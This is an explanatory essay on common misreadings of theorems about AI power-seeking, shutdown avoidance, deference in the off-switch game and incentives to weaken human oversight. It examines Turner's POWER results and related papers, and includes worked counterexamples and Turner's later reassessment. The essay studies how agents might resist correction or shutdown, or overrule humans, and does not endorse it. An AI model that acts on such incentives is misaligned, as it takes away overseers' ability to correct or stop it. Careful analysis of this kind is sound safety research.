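POWER does not require power over other people, though the two are easy to confuse. The four-state example contains no other agents, and a still has more POWER than off. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about an earlier version of the 2021 paper, Turner describes a bargain in which one roommate chooses today's ice-cream shop and the other chooses where they live next year. The first gains POWER at a low discount rate and the second at a high one, so an impatient person and a patient one can both gain POWER from the bargain.

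Seeking POWER is a property of individual actions, not a character trait. In the same post, Turner asks whether a clown gains power by stealing millions of dollars from criminals and then burning the money. He answers that the theft seeks POWER and burning the money gives up that POWER. An agent heading to b in the four-state example also does both. Going to a seeks POWER relative to going to off, but moving on from a to b lowers the agent's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2.

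POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In their example, one door leads to a choice of two permanent outcomes and another to a choice of three, but the agent can reach two of those three only by choosing one exact action for each from an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 2/3 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second. An agent that cannot find those actions would average 2/3 behind the first door but only 1/2 behind the second.

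Readers often take "optimal" to mean "intelligent" or "capable". *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 result almost in the words of its abstract, as a result about optimal policies, but does so under the heading "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". Turner and colleagues cautioned that "learned policies are rarely optimal", and a capable system need not be optimal either. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without playing optimally. An optimal policy can also be a mere list of one action for each of the four states, which involves no intelligence. The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given, so it cannot explain how a system develops one.

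In learning theory, regret is a difference between two reward totals, not an emotion. A program that always picks an arm worth 0.4 when another is worth 0.6 has an expected regret of 20 after 100 rounds, even if it never calculates that number. Some AI safety papers use the word in its ordinary sense. *The Veto Variable* describes an agent's interest in weakening human oversight as "a regret" when no worthwhile way to weaken it exists. This use is unrelated to the regret bounds in the mentor theorems.

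The "rational human" of the off-switch game never misjudges an action, a standard that even sensible people don't meet. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99% sure of being right defers only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time, so it would overrule a careful person who errs 5% of the time. The rational human also need not be well-meaning, because U is the action's value to that human. A rational human who wants something harmful will allow the agent to do it.

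### Claims that the proofs do not make

An action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. It seems natural to expect otherwise, but Turner and colleagues write in an appendix, "This intuition is wrong." Their counterexample works like the detour described earlier, where adding an arrow from *off* to *a* makes the POWER of *off* higher than that of *a*, yet going to *off* is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

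This happens because POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an option is best, not on by how much. With uniform rewards, off has the highest reward a third of the time, and starting there then gains an average of 1/4 per step. In the other two thirds of cases, off is a detour on the way to a or b. The detour barely lowers a very patient agent's average reward per step, because the loss happens once and the agent collects rewards for a very long time. The large gain therefore raises the mean more than the tiny losses lower it, even though the losses are twice as likely.

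Turner's blog post identifies skewed rewards as the cause of another exception. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the agent can enter either a dead end or a two-state corridor that leads to a choice between two permanent outcomes. The corridor's first state has more POWER than the dead end under both of the following distributions.

| Distribution of each reward | Probability that the dead end is optimal |
|---|---|
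| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.485 |
| Probability x² of falling below x | 0.51 |

Under the second distribution, more than half of draws are above the mean. The corridor's value is a weighted average of several draws, which tends to lie closer to the mean, so a single draw exceeds it slightly more than half the time.

Another mistake is to chain "for most" results. If most reward functions rank y at least as high as x, and most rank z at least as high as y, it doesn't follow that most of them rank all three in that order. Suppose three terminal states x, y and z have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order. For each pair, half of the six permutations favour one state and half the other, so both "for most" statements hold. Only one permutation ranks the states x, y, z from lowest to highest. Turner and colleagues give this warning in a footnote about their main example, saying that the inequalities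 "hold pairwise".

That example has a shutdown state, a left room with one state where the agent can remain, and a right room with two such states. Thorstad writes in a single line that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and going left at least as likely as shutting down. This is harmless as shorthand for two separate comparisons. But Thorstad also states that the line holds "for any discount rate", while the 2021 paper proves the comparison with shutdown only for average reward.

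With discounting it can be false, as when γ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the reward function gives 1 in seven of the example's eight states and 0 in the other.

- If the 0 is at shutdown, going left is optimal and shutting down is not.
- If the 0 is at the left room's entrance, shutting down is optimal and going left is not.
- If the 0 is at the one state in the left room where the agent can remain, shutting down is again optimal and going left is not.
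- In the other five cases, both are optimal.

Reward functions that favor shutdown therefore outnumber the others in this orbit by two to one. Thorstad explains in a footnote that the passage leaves out the undiscounted corollary to keep the mathematics simple. The slip doesn't help Thorstad's case against the theorem, because it credits Turner and colleagues with a stronger result than they proved.

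Thorstad also writes that agents tend to avoid "1-cycles" and defines these as states that lead only to themselves, which are terminal states. In the 2021 paper, a 1-cycle is any state where the agent can remain, and agents may still pass through it. In the four-state example, a is a 1-cycle because the agent can remain there. Under average reward, 16 of the 24 permutations make it optimal to end up somewhere other than a, but 16 also make it optimal to enter a, because 8 of those 16 make it optimal to go on to b.

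### From most goals to this agent

Some readers treat a count of reward functions as a forecast about a particular system. Turner (2022) comes close to this in the thesis abstract, writing that most agent goals conflict with ours and that the theorems therefore suggest "the agent would very probably resist correction". The step from "most" to "very probably" needs a measure over goals, which the theorems do not supply.

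Once a designer has chosen a program's reward, a count over other rewards has no bearing on what the program will do. Turner's blog post describes a tic-tac-toe position where one move keeps the game going, with five possible final boards still to come, and each of the other five moves ends it. If each final board can have any reward and the agent is very patient, the move that continues the game is optimal with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.1. But a program rewarded for winning takes a winning move whenever it has one, even though this ends the game.

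More careful citations specify what "most" refers to. *The Veto Variable* quotes the 2021 abstract, adds "Note the quantifier", and explains that the result covers most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all. It also describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic rather than experimental, because they assume that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training.

### Conditional results without their conditions

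The results on deference, preferences and mentors each show that an agent will behave in a certain way if certain conditions hold. People misread these results when they repeat the conclusions without the conditions.

| Slogan | Some of the missing conditions | A case where the slogan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty makes AI safe | The agent thinks the action could be harmful, and the human's decision depends on its value | An agent unsure whether an action is worth 1 or 10 gains nothing by deferring, and acts at once if waiting costs anything |
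| Shutdownable agents are impossible | The agent satisfies Thornley's six axioms and prefers either running or shutting down | An agent that values both equally can satisfy all six axioms and has no reason to touch its button |
| Asking for help guarantees safety | The mentor is safe, and the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations | An agent asks in every round and copies a mentor who has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe |

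The agent in the second row may not be useful, but that is a difficulty for designers, which is much weaker than impossibility.

*The Veto Variable* handles two of these results well. Its main argument is that an agent with a settled goal has an incentive to weaken human oversight. For agents uncertain of their objectives, it reports that deference is better "under the calibration and human-rationality conditions" of the off-switch literature. It also acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, as in Thornley's proposal, because it assumes that a single number can represent how well the agent is doing. Thornley's proposal rejects that assumption, so the two papers can both be right.

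When a condition fails, the theorem no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. In the off-switch game, an agent that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer, but a real system might still stop on request because it was trained to.

### Dismissing a theorem too quickly

A simple model can refute a general claim, so readers are wrong to dismiss a four-state model just because it is unlike the world. Suppose someone argues that a machine would avoid shutdown only if its designers gave it a survival instinct. In the four-state example, 16 of the 24 permutations lead the agent away from the off state under average reward, and none of them rewards survival as such. One counterexample defeats the argument, and adding detail to the world does not repair it. A small model gives much weaker support to a positive claim about what real agents will usually do, because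 the missing details could change the result.

Readers also commonly dismiss the theorems on the grounds that today's systems do not maximise reward. This is a serious objection to predicting a trained network's behaviour from the optimal policy for its reward function. It does not affect Thornley's theorems, which are about an agent's preferences rather than reward. It has less force against Turner and Tadepalli, who only require that permuting some parameter redirects the agent's choices. That parameter could be a goal the network acquired in training, if it has one.

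A lack of power-seeking in current systems does not refute the theorems either, because a count over reward functions does not imply that any given system should already seek power. Pierucci and colleagues cite a review that found no clear examples of fully intentional power-seeking, and they suggest that current systems are probably not sophisticated enough for it. The theorems do not establish that explanation, because they do not specify how sophisticated a system must be before it seeks power.

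### What Turner has said since

Turner has become a critic of the early work. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner argues that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and expects it to harm the intuitions of readers who haven't already absorbed the argument that reward is not the optimisation target. Turner adds that the follow-up with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically and moves away from optimal policies.

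Turner has made similar remarks elsewhere, including that this mistake is strong in the 2021 paper and weaker in the 2022 paper. Turner has since added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, and has written about misdirecting thousands of hours to power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. Turner also came to agree with a critic who had said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner's later view is that the theorems are still interesting when applied to a utility function that an agent uses in its own planning.

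These statements withdraw an interpretation of the theorems, but the proofs still hold. Anyone who cites the 2023 note as a retraction of the mathematics overlooks its first half. The 2021 paper's lead author now advises against citing that paper as a forecast about trained systems.

### Questions to ask about any such theorem

1. Over what does "most" range? It may cover the permutations of one reward function, the goals that fit an agent's training, or a probability distribution that somebody chose. None of these is a sample of real AI systems.
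2. What does the agent optimise, and how well? A result for average reward may fail with discounting, and a result for exact optimisers may fail for a system that stays close to its starting model.
3. How does the model represent shutdown? It could be one terminal state or several, with a reward that the agent collects once or at every step. Some models include only temporary interruptions.
4. What is the comparison? "Avoids shutdown" may mean that one particular action beats shutdown, or that all the alternatives together do. A regret bound may compare the agent with a perfect policy or with a fallible mentor.
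5. Which assumption does the work? Try removing each one in an example small enough to solve by hand, and see whether the conclusion survives.
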